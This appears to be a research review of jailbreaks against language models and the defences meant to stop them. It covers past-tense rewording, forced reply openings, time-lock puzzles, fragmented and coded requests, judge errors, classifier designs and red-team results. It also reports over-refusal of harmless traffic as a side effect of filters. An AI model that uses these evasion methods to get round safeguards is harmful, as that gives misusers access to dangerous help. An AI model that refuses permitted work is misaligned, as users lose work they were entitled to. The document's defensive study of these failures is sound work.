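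R2D2 fits this explanation because it is fairly robust to suffixes and weak against other attacks. Other defences fit less well. Latent adversarial training also optimises its attacks during training, yet people broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers, which are trained without optimised attacks. Nasr and colleagues also got past Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained with a min-max objective, and made the underlying model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

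These attacks may have succeeded because they lay outside the set used to train the defences, but that explanation is hard to test because it can account for any failure after the fact. For images, researchers can define the set in advance, for example as all changes that alter each pixel by less than some amount, but nobody has defined a comparable set for the prompts that a person might write.

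Circuit breakers do not fit well among defences trained on existing attacks, where Nasr and colleagues place them. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers rather than jailbreak prompts, and Li and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic. Its failure therefore needs an explanation other than training on existing attacks.

### Why refusal generalises poorly

In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks, which recent work such as *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* still cites. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For example, a model may understand a request in a cipher or a rare language without having learned to refuse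 requests in that form.

The past-tense result looks like mismatched generalisation. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the same requests reworded in the past tense. Rewording them as questions about the future worked less well, at 61%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more requests about the future, or that models treat historical questions as less harmful, but they tested neither idea.

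The gap in refusal training was easy to close. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests cut the attack's success on 50 other requests from 74% to zero. The model could learn to refuse these requests, but its earlier training had not taught it to. Developers seem to fix known attacks in much the same way. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o, though rewording requests in the past tense still got past GPT-4o's refusals.

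Another explanation, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Li and colleagues discuss, is that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. This would explain why GCG only needs to force a compliant opening, and why writing the start of the reply for Mistral 7B worked 95% of the time. It may also explain part of R2D2's weakness, since R2D2's training concentrates on how a reply begins. But shallow refusals cannot be the whole problem, because DERTA also trains the model to refuse at later points in the reply, and people still broke it 87.9% of the time.

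More recent work suggests that a jailbroken model may still recognise a request as harmful. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of questions that differed in one word, one harmful and one harmless. They copied the model's internal state at a single position, across a few neighbouring layers, from the harmful run into the harmless one, then checked whether the model refused. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word and had weakened by the end of the prompt.

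A GCG suffix comes after the request, and these models compute each position only from the text up to that point. The suffix therefore can't erase the harm signal that has already formed, but it can keep that signal from producing a refusal. Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses the earlier states, and it caught more than 85% of GCG attacks at a setting that also flagged 10% of XSTest's safe questions. For attacks like these, teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harm may be less useful than making sure that recognition leads to refusal. The signal may never form for encoded requests, which Hu and colleagues treat as a boundary case for their detector.

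### Errors in judging success

Some attack success rates depend heavily on which model judges the responses. Past-tense requests had a 98% success rate against R2D2 when GPT-4 was the judge, but 56% when Llama 3 70B was.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges against human labels for 6,642 replies, produced by five attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four common judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. But the test was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The study therefore can't show how many successful attacks that other judge missed.

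A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and samples a new reply each time, up to 10,000 times per request. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts is about 63%.

The study multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

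Automated judges can also undercount successful attacks. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 replies to GCG attacks by hand and found 48 successes. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of these and added 6 false ones, so it reported about a third fewer successes. Matching refusal phrases missed 7 successes and added 27 false ones. The classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 2 as less vulnerable and the human labels showed little difference. One person did all the labelling, and another might have labelled some replies differently.

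Other mistakes are bugs. In the *Systematic Evaluation* study, a phrase-matching judge measured attack success rates of 16.8% on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1, while a second judge measured 17.2% and 18.4%. At least 80 of the 472 responses the first judge counted as successes were refusals written with curly apostrophes, which its phrase list did not match.

These errors are unlikely to explain why the defences failed. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if people and GPT-4o agreed that it was. The low attack success rates in the original papers are more doubtful, because some of those papers relied on HarmBench's classifier. The gibberish that circuit breakers produce may be especially hard to judge, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test this.

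### What the impossibility results assume

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare is not enough to stop an attacker from bringing it out. They treat the model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s changes the odds of the bad part to

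[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The attacker picks text that the bad part is more likely to produce. If each sentence adds β to the logarithm of the second ratio on average, the two parts become equally likely after about log(1/α)/β sentences. With β = 1, that is 14 sentences when α is one in a million and 21 when α is one in a billion, so the attacker needs seven more sentences when the behaviour is a thousand times rarer.

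The proof assumes that α is above zero, that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the model accepts a long enough prompt. The last condition is easier to meet than it was in 2023 because models now accept much longer prompts. Fine-tuning is also unlikely to reduce α to exactly zero, since standard language models give every token some probability. It is less certain that a real model splits neatly into two parts. Wolf and colleagues found rough support for this in Meta's early LLaMA models, which is weak evidence about current ones. The theorem covers only the model itself, so a separate classifier might still block the attacker's text.

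*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that screen a model's prompts and outputs. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time can open it and comply, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The paper also shows that when harm is itself hard to assess, an output filter can fail even if it uses more computation than the model.

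These proofs depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. For example, the security of the best-known time-lock puzzle depends on there being no shortcut for repeated squaring modulo a product of two large primes. If somebody found one, the theorem would not be false, but it would need another kind of puzzle.

The other assumptions matter more in practice. The main theorem covers filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. That includes a small input classifier, but not a filter as large as the model or a detector that reads the model's internal states, such as the one Hu and colleagues built. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself need aligning. That is a serious problem if the developer distrusts the model, but less so if the concern is malicious users.

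Neither result shows how much effort an attack on a real chatbot takes. Wolf and colleagues give a prompt length that depends on α and β, and α is very hard to measure for a behaviour that almost never occurs. Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every fast filter, but their proof uses a model they admit is contrived. Filters can also miss much simpler disguises. The filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions.

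### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

The re-tests also do not establish how hard each defence is to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether the defences worked. The past-tense experiments give some idea of how much each side gains from extra effort.

A single rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The success rate began to level off after about ten tries and reached 88% after 20. Three tries would have been enough to pass 90% if every try had a 57% chance on every request, so the method worked much better on some requests than on others. On a different set of 50 requests, 100 tries each brought the rate to 100%.

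The fine-tuning data was cheap to produce, but training on it made the model considerably less useful. The table shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour changed as the share of past-tense refusals in its fine-tuning data increased. All figures are percentages. The harmless requests were borderline ones on the same topics as the harmful requests.

| Refusals in the data | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
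|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this trade-off. Even so, the developer would have protected the model against only one kind of rewording, and the attacker could try another.

Defenders have one advantage, which is that they train a defence once, while each attacker has to spend time separately. R2D2's training took 128 GPU-hours, and the successful human attacks on circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average, not counting the failures. A universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, removes this advantage because once one person finds it, everyone can use it.

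## Tests of deployed AI systems

Because many attackers can use the same universal jailbreak, developers no longer rely on refusal training alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published just before GPT-6 Astra was released, describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers, and offline detection of people who misuse the model.

A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer can retrain it without affecting the chatbot's abilities. Monitoring can detect a pattern across conversations that look harmless individually, and account enforcement can cut off an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

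### Training the filter instead of the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used attack data to train a filter. They started with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should allow and block. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for every category on the list. The team translated and paraphrased these and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also described known jailbreaks to a model and asked it to invent new ones, an approach they credit to the DeepMind team's 2022 work.

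One classifier reads the user's input. A second reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it at any token. Its training loss is

L = λ L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the classifier's estimate of that from the first t tokens, and BCE is the cross-entropy between the two. L_NTP is the ordinary next-word loss, which acts as a regulariser. Later in training, the team replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because a classifier that has cut off a reply can't take the decision back.

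The team then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six.

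The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it undeployable. Many of the best-scoring reports also exploited the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to compare the layers. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The small difference between the first two figures may understate the effect of refusal training, because participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by changing the question so much that even an unrestricted model's answer didn't count.

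The focus is on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it lets the attacker succeed at all of them together.

A later version used smaller classifiers and many more harmless examples. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same project, describes a week-long public test in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got answers to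 all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automated grader to tell them which answers were good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

### A cheaper filter that reads the whole exchange

Further testing revealed a structural weakness. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered in pieces through a longer text, and the output classifier could miss a reply in coded language because it did not receive the prompt that set up the code. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two attacks of this sort also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The difference between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could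 find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the chatbot has already computed those activations. Because the probe reads internal states, the main impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

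Training a probe to judge unfinished replies raises a problem. A harmful reply may open with harmless sentences, and the 2025 loss penalises the classifier for rating them harmless. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ = 1. If a harmless opening scores −3 and a harmful passage scores 3, the opening gets about 0.25% of the weight, so the probe can rate it correctly at almost no penalty.

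The table compares the four systems. A high-risk break is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The classifiers' cost is shown relative to that of the older design.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
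| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is impressive, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system broke as often per attempt as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement in over-refusal is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own build of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

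Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. They had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence about what a specialist team could do.

### Training the model as well

Developers still use adversarial training on the model itself alongside filters. OpenAI put more work into Astra's own refusals, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

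OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tests adversarial training. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, write jailbreaks, and half the prompts in each fixed test come from an attacker that supplied no training data. A second kind of test uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test, although the attackers in the second were quite different from those used in training. OpenAI ran all the tests without its production classifiers.

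This is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, which was a flaw in the evaluation of many academic defences. The fixed tests still exaggerate the progress between models. Attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores are partly a result of how the prompts were written.

OpenAI uses the term "adversarial training" for its work on prompt injection, where it trains Astra against GPT-Red. The share of malicious instructions hidden in outside content that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of what it was.

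### The UK AI Security Institute's record

Outside testers with more time and skill test systems harder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks companies' systems with the companies' cooperation and sends them the results. By December 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as an unguarded model of similar ability would.

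The effort required to jailbreak a system had risen sharply in at least one case. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but the second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the comparison covers only two systems in one heavily defended domain.

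Progress elsewhere was much slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its classifiers, and its developer can't recall the copies to fix them. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

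In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may no longer be the right measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In May, The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that Davies and his team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. But in June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its new model, Claude Fable 5, after thousands of hours of testing by several groups, including UK AISI.

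### Prices and break rates

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures a model's robustness by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes its toolkit, which combines the building blocks of known jailbreaks and tries them automatically. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

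An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyber requests alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and warns that passing its tests does not certify a model as secure.

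FAR.AI says the gap is fixable because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other companies already run defences against each class. The results for Fable 5 and Sol support this for known attacks. If xAI and Google copied those defences, their models would probably withstand the toolkit too, but they would still be exposed to attackers like UK AISI's, who develop new techniques when the known ones fail.

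Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

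1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent. Suppose an attack always works on 1.4% of requests and never on the rest. The average is the same, but someone with a request from the second group could repeat the attack forever without success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 51%, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

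Success was uneven in Gray Swan's public competition in November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 participants produced any breaks, although almost anyone who sent 1,260 messages would have succeeded at least once if attempts were independent and each had a 2.8% chance. Many of the others probably sent far fewer messages than average, but skill and the choice of target must also have mattered, since break rates ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

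### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable's classifiers are meant to keep other users from accessing the model's strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only low-risk behaviour.

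Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

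The US government cited national security when it ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the company had to infer that the concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and essentially amounted to asking the model to review code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

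The software developer Simon Willison introduced Anthropic's statement on his blog with "Well this is nuts" (Willison, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig was more measured in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

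Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market and which had not mentioned the exploit code in its first statement.

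The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

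The 99% figure applies to one technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to catch. Like the results of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests, the figure is weak evidence of protection against other attacks. FAR.AI's July results are more informative about Fable as a whole because they cover many techniques.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

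- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do;
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily other people could obtain it.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score high on ease, since a simple request seems to have been enough. Its overall severity then depends on the weight given to each criterion. A government worried about how quickly a technique could spread might reasonably weigh them differently from a developer that wants to keep its product on sale.

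The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity framework in November 2026. The same month, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
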